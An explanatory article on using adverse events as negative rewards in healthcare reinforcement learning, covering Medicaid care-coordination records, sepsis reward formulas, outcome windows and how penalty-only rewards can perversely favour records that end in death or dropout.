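# Adverse events as negative rewards in healthcare reinforcement learning

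## What does it mean to use an adverse event as a negative reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program uses a numerical score, called the reward, to learn which action to take in each situation. Researchers have applied it to healthcare decisions made in sequence, such as how much fluid to give a patient with sepsis or which patient a nurse should call next. The system's designers have to decide what to base the reward on. One option is to use only bad outcomes, so the reward is negative when the patient's record shows an adverse event, such as an unplanned emergency department visit, and zero otherwise.

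Waymark, a company in San Francisco, coordinates care for people insured through Medicaid. In *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2025) used the company's records to learn which kind of outreach to recommend for each patient. In two sentences on the reward, they describe a "conservative proxy" that gives adverse events a negative reward and everything else zero, which they say yields a "harm-centric objective consistent with safety". Whether a penalty on recorded events fits that description depends on what the events are and what the program does with them.

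### Medicaid and the coordinator's week

Medicaid is the main public health insurance programme for people with low incomes in the United States. *10 Things to Know About Medicaid* (Burns, Hinton and colleagues, 2025) explains that the states and the federal government pay for it jointly and the states run it within broad federal rules, so coverage differs a good deal between states. *April 2026 Medicaid & CHIP Enrollment* (2026), the federal count, put membership at 66.7 million people, or 73.9 million including the Children's Health Insurance Program.

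Some of these members have several chronic illnesses at once, often alongside depression, addiction, hunger or the threat of eviction. Health plans and provider organisations employ teams of community health workers, nurses and social care staff to keep in touch with them, which is known as "care coordination". The teams ring and visit people, book appointments, help with benefits claims and bring in a clinician or specialist service when needed. In *Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations*, Basu, Muralidharan and colleagues (2025) say such programmes aim to reduce acute care use, meaning emergency visits and hospital stays. They also say that physicians and nurses typically follow evidence-based protocols, while community health workers often have no standard guidance on which need to tackle first and rely on their own training and experience. A program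 that makes recommendations might fill that gap.

Suppose a coordinator is responsible for a member with diabetes who went to the emergency department last month. Each week the coordinator can text her, phone her, visit her at home or leave her alone. (The Waymark records distinguish nine actions, including referral to social services and escalation to a clinician.) A visit takes hours that the coordinator could spend on other members, while a text takes almost no time. Nobody knows in advance which of the four would help her.

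### State, action, reward, return, value, policy

An invented month of the coordinator's dealings with this member might look like this:

| Week | What the record shows on Monday | What the coordinator does | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergency visit last month, two open tasks | Texts | 0 |
| 2 | No reply to the text | Phones | 0 |
| 3 | Reached by phone, one missed prescription refill | Leaves her alone | −1 (emergency visit on Thursday) |
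| 4 | Emergency visit last week, refill still missing | Visits | 0 |

The second column holds the *state*, which is the information available to the program when somebody has to choose. In the Waymark data, this includes recent use of care, open tasks and how the member has responded to earlier contact. The third column holds the *action*, and the fourth holds the *reward*, the score that the designer assigns to what followed. The standard mathematical model for this, the Markov decision process, assumes that the chances of each next state depend only on the present state and the action. Real records seldom satisfy this assumption because they leave out much of the woman's week, such as a quarrel with her landlord or a neighbour who drives her to the clinic.

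A *policy* is a rule that specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. "Phone anyone who has missed a refill" is part of a policy. The coordinators' current habits also amount to a policy, even though nobody has written it down.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a patient's record, usually with later rewards discounted. If the weekly rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂, … and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … With γ at 0.9, the month above has a return of 0.9² × (−1), or −0.81. The same emergency visit in week 1 would have made the return −1, so discounting reduces the penalty for an event that happens later.

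One month's return depends partly on luck. The *value* of a state is the average return expected when a given policy is followed from that state. Suppose a hundred members begin a month with records like this woman's and the coordinators carry on as they do now. If the average return over those hundred months is −0.15, then −0.15 is an estimate of the value of her week-1 state under the current policy. An action also has a value, which is the expected return if the coordinator takes that action this week and follows the current policy afterwards. If the value of phoning the member were −0.12 and the value of leaving her alone were −0.17, a program built to maximise value would recommend the phone call.

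These definitions come from *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020). In it, the reward function defines what the program should do, and the learning algorithm works out how to do it. In the coordinator's case, only the last column of the table defines what the program should do. When the woman's blood sugar improves, or she gets her benefits restored and stops skipping meals, the score changes only if that prevents an emergency visit.

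### Learning from old records

In classic reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a reward, adjusts its policy and acts again. Levine and colleagues point out that collecting experience this way is expensive or dangerous in many fields, including healthcare. A program that learned on live patients would sometimes have to withhold help from a high-risk member just to find out what happens. Researchers therefore use *offline reinforcement learning*, which learns a policy only from past records. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, a review of the field, Zhao (2026) also writes that offline learning dominates in medicine because unsafe exploration is unacceptable.

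That reason is weaker for text messages than for drugs in intensive care. Zhao notes that a low-cost message can support cautious learning in live use, and mobile health researchers have run trials that repeatedly randomise the prompts sent to each person. The Medicaid programmes may use old records as much for practical reasons as for ethical ones, since the records already exist in large numbers, with Waymark's covering 2.77 million decisions.

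Learning from records has drawbacks, though. Coordinators choose whom to visit partly for reasons that never enter the data. If they visit the members who sound worst on the phone, the records will contain home visits followed by hospital admissions, and a naive analysis could suggest that visits harm people. Even a large dataset may also have too little evidence about some decisions. Zhao remarks that millions of records can hold almost no evidence about a rare action in a rare state.

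The same restriction applies when researchers evaluate a learned policy, because they cannot run it and count the emergency visits. *Off-policy evaluation* uses past records to estimate how a policy that was not in use would have performed. One common version, fitted Q evaluation, repeatedly fits a model of the expected future return of each action. The estimate is valid only under assumptions about what the records contain, and, as Zhao stresses, it does not measure whether staff would follow the recommendations or how their work would change in response.

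### Two meanings of "adverse event"

In patient safety, an adverse event is harm caused by care, such as a reaction to a drug, an infection from a catheter, or an injury in surgery. A patient who gets worse because their disease progressed has had a bad outcome, but not an adverse event in this sense.

The Medicaid papers use the phrase differently. *Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) defines an adverse event as a near-term unplanned use of acute care, such as an emergency department visit or a hospital admission, that follows a decision, whether or not the decision caused it. If the coordinator texts the woman on Monday and she is in hospital with appendicitis on Thursday, her admission counts against the text as an adverse event. If the coordinator's advice leads her to take the wrong dose and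 she feels ill at home for a week without seeking care, her illness does not count, although a patient-safety officer would call it an adverse event.

The difference matters more in this setting than it might in a hospital. *Test-Time Learning and Inference-Time Deliberation for Efficiency-First Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) states that texts, calls, video and in-person visits all carry low clinical risk, though the feasibility-guided paper warns of missed clinical windows and unnecessary escalations. If outreach rarely injures anyone, then most of the events behind the negative rewards are illnesses, accidents and failures of access rather than injuries from outreach. A well-timed call might have prevented some of these events but could not have prevented many others. All three papers still call the recorded event "harm", and a reader who takes that word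 in its patient-safety sense will think the penalty measures something narrower and more serious than it does.

To put such an event into a reward, the designer first needs an *event indicator*, a variable equal to 1 if a defined event is recorded within a set time, called the *outcome window*, and 0 otherwise. A one-week window would have counted the Thursday visit in the table against the week 3 decision alone, while a one-month window would have counted it against the text and the phone call as well. This indicator is a *proxy label*, a recorded quantity that stands in for the outcome the designer cares about. The designer here presumably cares about the member's health, or at least the part of it that coordination can affect, but the indicator records only whether she went to a hospital.

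A patient can have an acute care visit for ordinary reasons without having been harmed. Patel, Baum and Basu (2024), in *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost*, observe that patients on Medicaid often have limited access to primary care, and that this leads to high use of emergency departments and hospitals for conditions that are not emergencies. Such a visit may be a sensible choice for someone whose clinic has no appointments. Two of those three authors also wrote the 2025 Medicaid papers, so the group describes the reward as a "proxy" knowing that a visit and a harm are different things.

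"Conservative" is harder to define. In offline reinforcement learning, the word usually describes algorithms that penalize actions with little support in the records. When applied to a reward, it seems to mean something else, perhaps that the reward excludes unverified benefits and counts only events that plainly appear in the data. A policy trained on such a reward will not necessarily be cautious with patients.

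### Why designers choose it

The feasibility-guided paper gives only one explicit reason for its choice of reward, which is consistency with safety. The practical reasons are easy to infer. Hospitals already document and bill for emergency visits and admissions, so using these events as a reward requires no surveys, chart reviews or clinician time. The reward also matches the programmes' purpose, so a plan that pays for care coordination to reduce acute care use will find it easy to accept.

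It also helps that an adverse event is binary. Most clinical goals can't be captured in a single number, and a designer who rewards several of them has to weight them against each other. Zhao observes that such weights embed judgements about timing, severity and trade-offs. The Waymark group used a weighted reward in its work on preventing acute care events. It combines a penalty for acute events with credit for a falling risk score, a bonus for events avoided, another for matching the intervention to the member's main problem, and penalties for breaking clinical constraints. An auditor can check a reward of −1 in the simpler design by looking for the visit, but checking the Waymark reward requires asking how the risk score works and why each bonus is the size it is.

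The simple indicator can also serve as both the objective and the safety check. In the feasibility-guided paper, the risk model learns to predict the label "reward below zero", and its predictions determine which situations count as safe enough to learn from. Using one column of data for both purposes keeps the system small enough for a health plan's staff to inspect, but an error in that column affects both.

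Using an adverse event as a negative reward still involves the judgements about whose troubles count that a composite reward would express in its weights, even if no one states them. A single fixed penalty for any acute event treats an admission for heart failure and an emergency visit for toothache as equally bad, and it ignores pain, loneliness or hunger that never leads to a hospital visit.

Whether an adverse event makes a good negative reward depends on three questions. What does a program learn from a score that is always zero or negative? Which harms does the recorded event miss, and which recorded events are not harms? How much would the recommendations have changed if the designer had chosen a different event, a longer window or a heavier penalty?

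## How is a patient's record turned into a reward?

The feasibility-guided paper gives "acute event indicators" as an example of what its reward penalises. Turning those indicators into a numerical reward for each decision requires at least six choices. Two teams could differ on every choice and still both describe the result as a penalty for adverse events.

### The designer's choices

The designer first chooses an event that matters to patients and happens often enough for an algorithm to learn from it. Death matters most, and in intensive care it is also common. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) covers 17,898 patients with sepsis, a severe infection that makes organs fail, of whom 2,315 (13%) died. Few Medicaid members die within weeks of a phone call, so a care-coordination program needs a more frequent event. Basu and colleagues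 chose an unplanned emergency visit or admission, but even that followed only about 1.8% of the decisions in the Waymark data.

The data source limits which events are available. Insurance claims, the bills that hospitals and clinics send to the health plan, cover visits to many hospitals, but they tend to arrive late and often give a date without an hour. If a coordinator phones a member on the day she goes to the emergency department, the claims may not show whether the call or the visit came first. Clinical notes describe things that nobody billed for, but a person or a program has to read them. Intensive care records are much denser, because staff measure blood pressure, blood chemistry and organ function often enough for a designer to score the patient every four hours.

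The reward also depends on the outcome window, the period after a decision in which events count toward its reward. Basu and colleagues define their event as "near-term", which could mean three days or thirty. A short window misses slow effects, such as a benefits application that prevents a crisis two months later, while a long one includes events unrelated to the decision. Suppose a member goes to the emergency department twice a year on average, at random times, whatever the coordinator does. A 7-day window after any given decision has about a 4% chance of containing a visit, and a 30-day window has about a 15% chance, so the longer window adds a lot of noise to the rewards a program learns from.

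Several decisions may precede the same visit, so the designer must also choose which of them to penalise. The rule could penalise only the last decision before the visit, penalise every decision whose window contains the visit, or split one penalty among those decisions. When each time step is a decision rather than a week, as in the Waymark data, penalising them all makes the number of penalties depend on how many decisions were made shortly before the visit. Suppose a coordinator phones one member four times in the week before an emergency visit, and texts another member once in the week before hers. With a 7-day window, the first visit produces four penalties and the second produces one, although the coordinator probably kept phoning the first member because that member was getting worse.

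If the penalty is the only number in the reward, its size doesn't affect which policy is best. Multiplying every reward by 100 also multiplies every return by 100, though some learning algorithms are sensitive to the scale. Once the reward includes a second number, as when an admission carries a heavier penalty than an emergency visit, their relative sizes can change which policy is best. The Waymark group's mixed reward, with its several bonuses, depends on such relative sizes, as do rewards that weigh a drug's benefit against its toxicity.

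The size of a penalty can be hard to work out from published results. Basu and colleagues' data contain about 16.5 decisions per member, and an event followed 1.82% of decisions. With a penalty of −1 per event and no discounting, the average return would be about −0.30. Basu and colleagues report averages of −0.184 for women and −0.195 for men, so presumably they discounted later events, used a smaller penalty or divided the records differently.

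The designer also has to decide how to interpret the end of a record. The patient may have recovered, moved to another state, lost her coverage or died at home. A reward based only on visits and admissions treats all four alike, because no further penalties appear. The outcome windows for the last few decisions also run past the end of the data. The designer can drop those decisions, count the missing days as free of events, or add a separate score for how the patient's case ended. Designers of intensive care systems often add such a score.

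### The bare indicator over eight weeks

The simplest design, the bare indicator, fits on one line. For the decision at time t,

rₜ = −c if a listed event occurs within w days of the decision, and rₜ = 0 otherwise.

Here c is the size of the penalty and w is the length of the outcome window. The list of events, the data source and the rule for assigning penalties to decisions are not in the formula, but they affect the rewards just as much.

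The invented example above continues for four more weeks, with one decision about the member with diabetes every Monday. On Thursday of week 3 she goes to the emergency department with a sore throat because her clinic has closed for the evening. On Friday of week 6 she enters hospital for a gallbladder operation that her surgeon booked months ago. The hospital sends her home with new blood pressure tablets at too high a dose, and on Saturday of week 7 she gets dizzy, falls and bruises her hip. She doesn't report the fall at the time or see a doctor, so nobody bills for it. She mentions it when the coordinator phones the following Monday, and the coordinator types it into the notes.

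The table shows her record's score under four rules, with c set to 1. The first two rules count any emergency visit or admission, and the third counts only unplanned ones. For the fourth, a clinician reads the whole chart, including the notes, and marks only injuries caused by medical care.

| Week | What happens after Monday's decision | Any visit or admission, 7 days | Any visit or admission, 30 days | Unplanned only, 7 days | Chart-reviewed harm, 7 days |
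|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Nothing | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Emergency visit (Thursday) | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | Nothing | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Nothing | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Planned admission (Friday) | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | Fall at home (Saturday) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 8 | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | −2 | −6 | −1 | −1 |
| Return (γ = 0.9) | | −1.40 | −4.69 | −0.81 | −0.53 |

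The first rule penalizes the week 6 decision for an operation the member needed and the coordinator may have helped her attend. A program trained on many such records could learn to favour actions that lead people to miss planned surgery.

The 30-day rule has the same fault and adds another, which is that its windows overlap, so one event can penalize several decisions. The emergency visit penalizes the decisions of weeks 1, 2 and 3, and the operation penalizes those of weeks 3, 4, 5 and 6. The two events produce six penalties rather than seven because the rule uses an indicator, which cannot go above 1, so week 3 gets a single penalty for both. The coordinator's home visit in week 4 was a sensible response to the emergency visit, but it gets a penalty because of an operation eighteen days later. In a longer record with weekly decisions, every event would penalize four or five decisions.

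The return already includes later rewards, so overlapping windows also count the same event more than once. Under the 7-day rule, the emergency visit takes 0.81 off the week 1 return. Under the 30-day rule, it takes off 1 + 0.9 + 0.81, or 2.71. A designer can make the window only as long as the gap between decisions, so that each event counts once, and use the discount factor to allow for slow effects. A longer window makes more sense for a model that predicts the event directly without adding up future rewards.

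The two zeros at the bottom of the 30-day column are also uncertain, because the windows for weeks 7 and 8 run past the end of the record. An emergency visit in week 9 would turn both into −1.

If the record reliably marks which admissions were planned, counting only unplanned events excludes the operation and leaves the sore throat. Chart review counts the fall instead of the sore throat, so the last two columns have the same sum but share no events. The reviewer catches the fall only because the coordinator wrote it down. Even then, the penalty applies to the coordinator's decision in week 7, although the error was a hospital doctor's prescription.

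### Survival or death as the final score

Sepsis researchers met the same choices earlier and mostly made them differently. They had an outcome that nobody disputes, so many of them attached a large reward to the end of the record. Raghu and colleagues used

r = +15 if the patient survives the intensive care stay, and r = −15 if not.

The size of the reward varies between systems. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, report that a well-known 2018 system called the AI Clinician used plus and minus 100. Sukovic and Radanovic (2024), in *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, evaluated their sepsis policies with plus and minus 1. If the reward includes nothing else, the best policy is the same at either size.

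The choice of which deaths to count matters more. *medDreamer* (Xu, Perera and colleagues, 2025) uses death within 90 days as the outcome for sepsis. Under that rule, a patient who leaves intensive care alive and dies at home six weeks later would earn the negative reward, whereas Raghu and colleagues' rule would give the positive one. Both teams' treatment records stop 48 hours after the onset or diagnosis of sepsis, so in *medDreamer* the last recorded decision can receive a penalty for a death nearly three months later, after many treatments that the program has no data on.

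A final score also gives the program little to learn from along the way. Raghu and colleagues divided up to 72 hours of care into four-hour steps, giving as many as 18 decisions about fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and a single score at the end rates them all together. A patient may survive despite a bad decision at hour 8. The difficulty of working out which decisions affected the outcome is called the credit assignment problem. Riachi and colleagues note that giving rewards only at the end makes this problem worse and increases the amount of data needed. They add that a score for survival alone leaves out other aims, such as a shorter stay or a lower cost.

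### Changes in organ failure and lactate

Raghu and colleagues dealt with this by scoring every four-hour step as well. They used two measurements. The SOFA score rates six organ systems from 0 to 4 and adds up the ratings, so a higher total means more organ failure. (Part of it depends on the treatment itself, since the circulation rating rises with the dose of vasopressor.) Lactate is a substance in the blood that builds up when tissues are short of oxygen. The reward for a step is

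r = −0.025 × [1 if SOFA is unchanged and above 0, else 0] − 0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate).

If a patient's SOFA score rises from 8 to 10 and lactate rises from 2 to 3 millimoles per litre, the reward for that step is −1.77, with −0.25 from the SOFA score and −1.52 from lactate. If SOFA then falls to 9 and lactate to 2.5, the next reward is +1.05. The first term is a small penalty that applies when the SOFA score doesn't change, and it is the same whether the score stays at 2 or at 20.

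The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Raghu and colleagues applied it to changes in lactate because the largest changes were far bigger than the average ones, and they did not want the step rewards to outweigh the final reward of plus or minus 15. Without tanh, a jump of 8 in lactate would subtract 16 points, more than the 15 subtracted for a death. With tanh, a change in lactate can add or subtract at most 2 points in a step.

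With these coefficients, a rise of 1 in lactate carries the same penalty as a rise of about 12 points in SOFA, which is half the scale. The cap also makes the penalty for a sudden rise in lactate smaller than the total reward for a gradual fall of the same size. Suppose lactate jumps by 4 in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next four. Leaving out discounting, the jump subtracts 2.00 from the reward and the four falls add 6.09, so the lactate term gives a net gain of about 4 points even though lactate is back at its starting level. The term would therefore reward treatment that lets lactate spike and then brings it down slowly, which can affect a learned policy even if nobody intended it.

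### Changes in the predicted risk of death

Choosing separate weights for organs and lactate is awkward, and a statistical model can do it instead. Peng, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small neural network to estimate the probability of death, p, from a patient's current measurements. They then rewarded each step by the fall in the log-odds of death:

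r = log(p / (1 − p)) before the step − log(p / (1 − p)) after the step.

If the predicted risk falls from 20% to 10%, the reward is +0.81. If it falls from 50% to 40%, the reward is +0.41, because log-odds stretch differences at low and high risks. Peng and colleagues chose log-odds because the predicted probabilities varied over a fairly small range. Across more than 186,000 steps, the rewards were between −3 and 3.

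Unlike the lactate reward, this one gives nothing for a spike followed by a full recovery. When the rewards for a stay are added without discounting, the middle terms cancel, leaving the predicted log-odds of death at the start minus those at the end. But the program is now trained to improve the last prediction. Whether the patient lived affects the reward only through the data used to train the predictor, which was right in 73.1% of test cases. Peng and colleagues also used this reward to compare policies. They estimated a value of 3.76 for the physicians and up to 5.72 for their best combination of methods, but these values describe predicted risk and are not counts of lives saved.

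There is a known way to add step rewards without changing which policy is best. Riachi and colleagues describe a 1999 result by Ng and colleagues, called potential-based reward shaping. The designer picks any function Φ that gives each state a number, such as the negative of the predicted risk of death, keeps the original reward for survival, and adds

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state).

Any bonus for reaching a better state is then offset when the patient leaves it, so the program can't gain by making someone worse and then better. A poor choice of Φ may slow learning but doesn't change the best policy. As Riachi and colleagues point out, neither the 2017 reward nor the log-odds reward has this form. Because of the tanh, the lactate term is not a difference between two state scores. Peng and colleagues omit γ and use the change in risk to replace a survival reward rather than add to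 one. Both designs may still produce good policies, but neither guarantees that the highest-scoring policy is also the best for survival.

### The same formulas in 2025 and 2026

People still use the 2017 formula despite the warning. Xu and colleagues' system keeps the formula's three terms and its positive or negative final score, and clinicians set the constants. For patients on ventilators, they score each step by whether blood oxygen stays between 94% and 98% and mean blood pressure between 70 and 80 mmHg. The bonus for a value in range is twice the penalty for a value outside it.

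Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TECM*, simplify the design for a study of heparin, a drug that prevents clots, in patients with sepsis after surgery. Each step earns one point of reward for every point that SOFA falls, and the step before a death gets −15. A death therefore weighs as much as 15 points of SOFA. In the 2017 formula, which also uses −15, it weighs as much as 120 points, because each point counts for 0.125. Liu and colleagues also test a smoothed version of the score. Ordinary SOFA gives platelet counts of 102 and 149 the same rating and a count of 99 a worse one, so a trivial change can earn a penalty and a large one can earn nothing.

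*medR* (2026), a paper on designing rewards for clinical use, confirms that combinations of step and final rewards are common. The step rewards it examines correlate poorly with mortality when used alone. Policies trained on simple combinations did well on its survival measure but badly on another of its three objectives, because they earned bonuses for keeping patients stable without moving them towards discharge. *medR* therefore shrinks the bonus over time, so that stabilising a patient early earns more than stabilising her late.

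The 2017 coefficients have also reached language models. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, trained a small language model to recommend fluids and vasopressors for sepsis. In the reinforcement learning stage its patients are simulated. A second model, trained on intensive care records, predicts how each patient would respond, and the reward scores the predictions. Wu and colleagues use −0.025, −0.125 and −2 for the steps, with the same tanh, and plus or minus 15 at the end. They then add two penalties that the older designs lack:

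- −10 for breaking a sepsis guideline, such as the rule to start or increase vasopressors if mean blood pressure stays below 65 mmHg after fluids;
- −5 if the program keeps running simulations and never commits to a treatment.

Unlike everything above, the guideline penalty depends on the program's action rather than the patient's later outcome. It needs no outcome window, and it is clear which decision to penalize. Its weakness is that a guideline is only a general rule. In the test data, clinicians' recorded decisions followed these guidelines 94.76% of the time, so about one in twenty would count as a violation, and some of those clinicians presumably had good reasons. The trained model reached 97.95%, which is not surprising because it was penalized for violations. A better check is Wu and colleagues' separate measure of extreme under- and overdosing, which they kept out of training.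 The model's rate was 0.22%, against 0.54% for the clinicians.

Finally, to keep training stable, Wu and colleagues multiply the total reward by 0.1 and clip it to the range from −2 to 2. Clipping can weaken the penalties. Leaving the step rewards aside, a patient who survives scores 1.5, or 0.5 if the program broke a guideline, so the violation lowers the score by 1 point. A patient who dies scores −1.5, and a violation would bring that to −2.5, but clipping limits it to −2, so the same violation lowers the score by only half a point. If the program also received the −5 penalty for never reaching a decision, the score would not fall any further.

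## What does a system learn when it is only ever penalised?

The bare adverse-event indicator is a penalty-only reward. A system trained on it learns to estimate how many recorded events lie ahead and to choose the actions that minimise that number. This is close to what a health plan wants, but the number also falls when a patient dies or leaves the programme.

### The value is an expected count of events

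Write Iₜ for the event indicator at decision t and c, as before, for the size of the penalty, so that the reward is −c × Iₜ. The return is then −c × (I₀ + γI₁ + γ²I₂ + …). The value is the average return, and the average of an indicator is the probability that it equals 1, so

V = −c × [P(event after decision 0) + γ × P(event after decision 1) + γ² × P(event after decision 2) + …].

The value is −c times the expected discounted number of recorded events, where c is the penalty per event. If c is 1, the value of −0.15 in the coordinator's example means about fifteen expected discounted emergency visits per hundred such months.

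The value can never exceed zero because probabilities are never negative, and it equals zero only when no adverse event can happen. A member who has got her diabetes under control and a member who sits at home in pain without seeing a doctor can both have a value of zero.

The value reflects how many events are expected, not how many people will have one. An undiscounted value of −0.30 could mean that thirty members in a hundred will each have one visit, or that ten will each have three. The value can be read as a probability only when the event ends the record, as death does. If c is 1 and there is no discounting, the value is minus the probability of dying, because a patient can die only once. With discounting, the value also depends on when death occurs. If γ is 0.9, a death certain to occur in ten steps has a value of −0.35, the same as a 35% chance of dying immediately.

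### Equal risk gives equal value

The value of an action a in state s has two parts:

Q(s, a) = −c × P(event follows a) + γ × (expected value of the next state).

Suppose the coordinator can either text the woman with diabetes or spend two hours getting her food benefits restored. If her risk of an emergency visit is 5% this week under either choice, and the two choices also carry equal risk in later weeks, both actions get the same value, even if restoring the benefits means she eats much better. The coordinator's two hours don't count either, although they could have gone to helping somebody else.

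Estimated values are almost never exactly equal, so when actions are tied, small errors in the estimates decide which one ranks first. These errors matter a great deal when events are rare. Suppose one action lowers the event rate in the Waymark data from 1.8% of decisions to 1.6%. Even if coordinators had assigned the two actions at random, detecting the difference reliably would take about 67,000 decisions of each kind, by a standard calculation. The Waymark records contain enough decisions to estimate an average effect over all members, but probably not the effect for women with diabetes who missed a refill last week. For groups that narrow, there may be little reason to prefer the top-ranked action to the second or third.

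### When the record stops

Suppose a patient faces ten more periods, with a 0.2 chance of an emergency visit in each. With c = 1 and no discounting, her value under ordinary care is 10 × (−0.2) = −2.

Now suppose there is an action that carries a 50% chance of killing her immediately and otherwise changes nothing. If the reward gives death a score of zero, the value of this action is

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−2) = −1.

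A program that maximises value would choose an option worth −1 over one worth −2. Discounting moves both numbers closer to zero but leaves them in the same order.

This happens because of how learning algorithms handle the last row of a record. For every earlier row, the algorithm adds the reward to the estimated value of the next state. The last row has no next state, so the algorithm usually adds zero. Zero is an ordinary or poor value when rewards can be positive, but it is the best possible value when the only rewards are penalties. Every record gets this value when it ends, regardless of why it ended.

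Penalising death fixes this only if the penalty is large enough. If death carries a penalty of D, the risky action is worth 0.5 × (−D) + 0.5 × (−2), which is below −2 only when D is greater than 2. More generally, for any chance of death q and any expected future penalty L, the action is worth −qD − (1 − q)L, which is worse than −L exactly when D exceeds L. The penalty for death therefore has to exceed the total penalty the patient would otherwise be expected to accumulate, which is largest for the sickest patients. With a discount factor γ and at most one penalty of size c per step, L can't be more than c / (1 − γ), so any D above that is large enough for every patient. If γ is 0.99, this means scoring a death as worse than 100 emergency visits.

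Even a D that passes this test may be too small. If D is 3 in the ten-period example, an action that kills half the patients and prevents every future emergency visit in the other half is worth −1.5, which is still better than −2. D is in effect an exchange rate between deaths and emergency visits, and a designer who leaves death out of the reward has set that rate at zero. The final scores of plus and minus 15 in the sepsis systems at least make the value placed on death explicit.

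In care coordination, phone calls are more likely to cut off later penalties by making a member leave the programme than by causing her death. Suppose a run of daily calls gives a member a 50% chance of asking to be taken off the list. If her record stops when she leaves, her later emergency visits aren't counted, and the calls look helpful. Conversely, helping a high-risk member renew her Medicaid coverage can look harmful because it keeps her later visits in the data. A designer can reduce this bias by continuing to count visits in the claims after a member leaves the programme, as long as she stays insured. If she drops out of the claims as well, the designer can add an estimate of her remaining penalties instead of counting them as zero.

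Zhao notes that a reward based on length of stay can favour premature discharge. The penalty for each day in hospital stops when the patient goes home, whether or not she is ready.

### A constant added to every step

A designer might try to avoid the zero ceiling by adding 1 to every reward, so that a period without an event scores 1 instead of 0 and a period with an event scores 0 instead of −1. The new scores carry the same information.

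Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) show in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* that, if the process never ends, adding a constant b to every reward adds b / (1 − γ) to the value of every action and so does not change their ranking. But patients' records end, and at different times. Without discounting, the constant adds b times the expected number of remaining steps to an action's value. If an action shortens the record, the constant is added fewer times, which can change the ranking.

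The ten-period patient shows how much this matters. In the table, death still scores zero and ends the record.

| Constant added to each period | Ordinary care | Action with a 50% chance of death | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −1 | Risky action |
| 0.1 | −1 | −0.5 | Risky action |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | Ordinary care |

A constant of 1 reverses the best policy, although no event or probability has changed. The constant rewards the program for each period the patient remains in the data. That is roughly right when records end in death but wrong when they end in recovery, because the program would then earn more reward by keeping people in treatment.

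Potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, does not have this side effect. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) uses it to add distance hints to a simulated cleaning robot's reward. Adding a constant b to every reward gives the same guarantee only if the designer also replaces the last b in each record with b / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, as though the patient went on collecting b for ever. Every record then gains the same discounted total, whatever its length.

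### Medical dead-ends: a penalty that reads as a probability

Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) used a penalty-only reward in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, and avoided the ending problem by penalising the bad ending itself. They wanted to find treatments to avoid rather than the best treatment. They argued that old records rarely vary enough to identify the best choice, but may vary enough to show that a particular choice usually ends badly.

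They define a *dead-end* as a state from which death follows whatever anyone does next. A *rescue* state is one from which recovery is certain, provided that somebody finds the right treatment at every later step. The method then sets up two copies of the same decision problem, both without discounting:

- In the first, the reward is −1 for a step that ends in death and 0 for every other step. Its best achievable value is Q_D, which lies between −1 and 0.
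- In the second, the reward is +1 for a step that ends in recovery and 0 for every other step. Its best achievable value is Q_R, which lies between 0 and 1.

Death ends the record, so it can be penalised only once, and −Q_D is therefore a probability. Fatemi and colleagues prove that it is the sum of three probabilities: that the treatment leads to immediate death, that it leads to a dead-end, and that the patient reaches some other state but dies later despite the best possible care. Suppose a dose of vasopressor has a 10% chance of leading to immediate death and a 20% chance of leading to a dead-end. In the remaining 70% of cases, the patient reaches a state where one in ten would die even with ideal treatment. Then −Q_D is 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.07, or 0.37. This is the minimum probability of death after that dose, because real care later will be less than ideal. Likewise, Q_R is the maximum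 probability of recovery.

The rule for limiting risky treatments follows from this. If π(s, a) is the probability that a policy gives treatment a in state s, the rule is

π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a).

A doctor following this rule would give the dose above to at most 63% of patients in that state. Fatemi and colleagues call this treatment security, and prove that if a treatment has at least an 80% chance of causing immediate death or a dead-end, a policy that obeys the rule will use that treatment at most 20% of the time.

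The rule caps each treatment by its own risk without comparing treatments, so one with a 30% risk of death may still be used 70% of the time when another has a 5% risk. In a true dead-end, every treatment has a value of −1 and a cap of zero, so no policy can satisfy the rule. This is the most extreme form of the tie problem, since the values don't help a doctor choose a treatment that relieves pain over one that causes it. The rule also fails for emergency visits, which do not end the record. The ten-period patient has a value of −2, so her cap would be −1, which is not a valid probability.

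#### What the sepsis records showed

Fatemi and colleagues tried the method on 19,611 intensive care patients with sepsis from a Boston hospital, of whom 1,881 died. They divided each stay into four-hour steps, each with 44 measurements and 25 possible treatments, which combined five levels of fluid with five of vasopressor. One neural network summarised the patient's history as a state, and two more estimated Q_D and Q_R. Because deaths were rare, every training batch of 64 steps included two final steps from patients who had died. For testing, they set aside 2,660 patients who survived and 282 who died.

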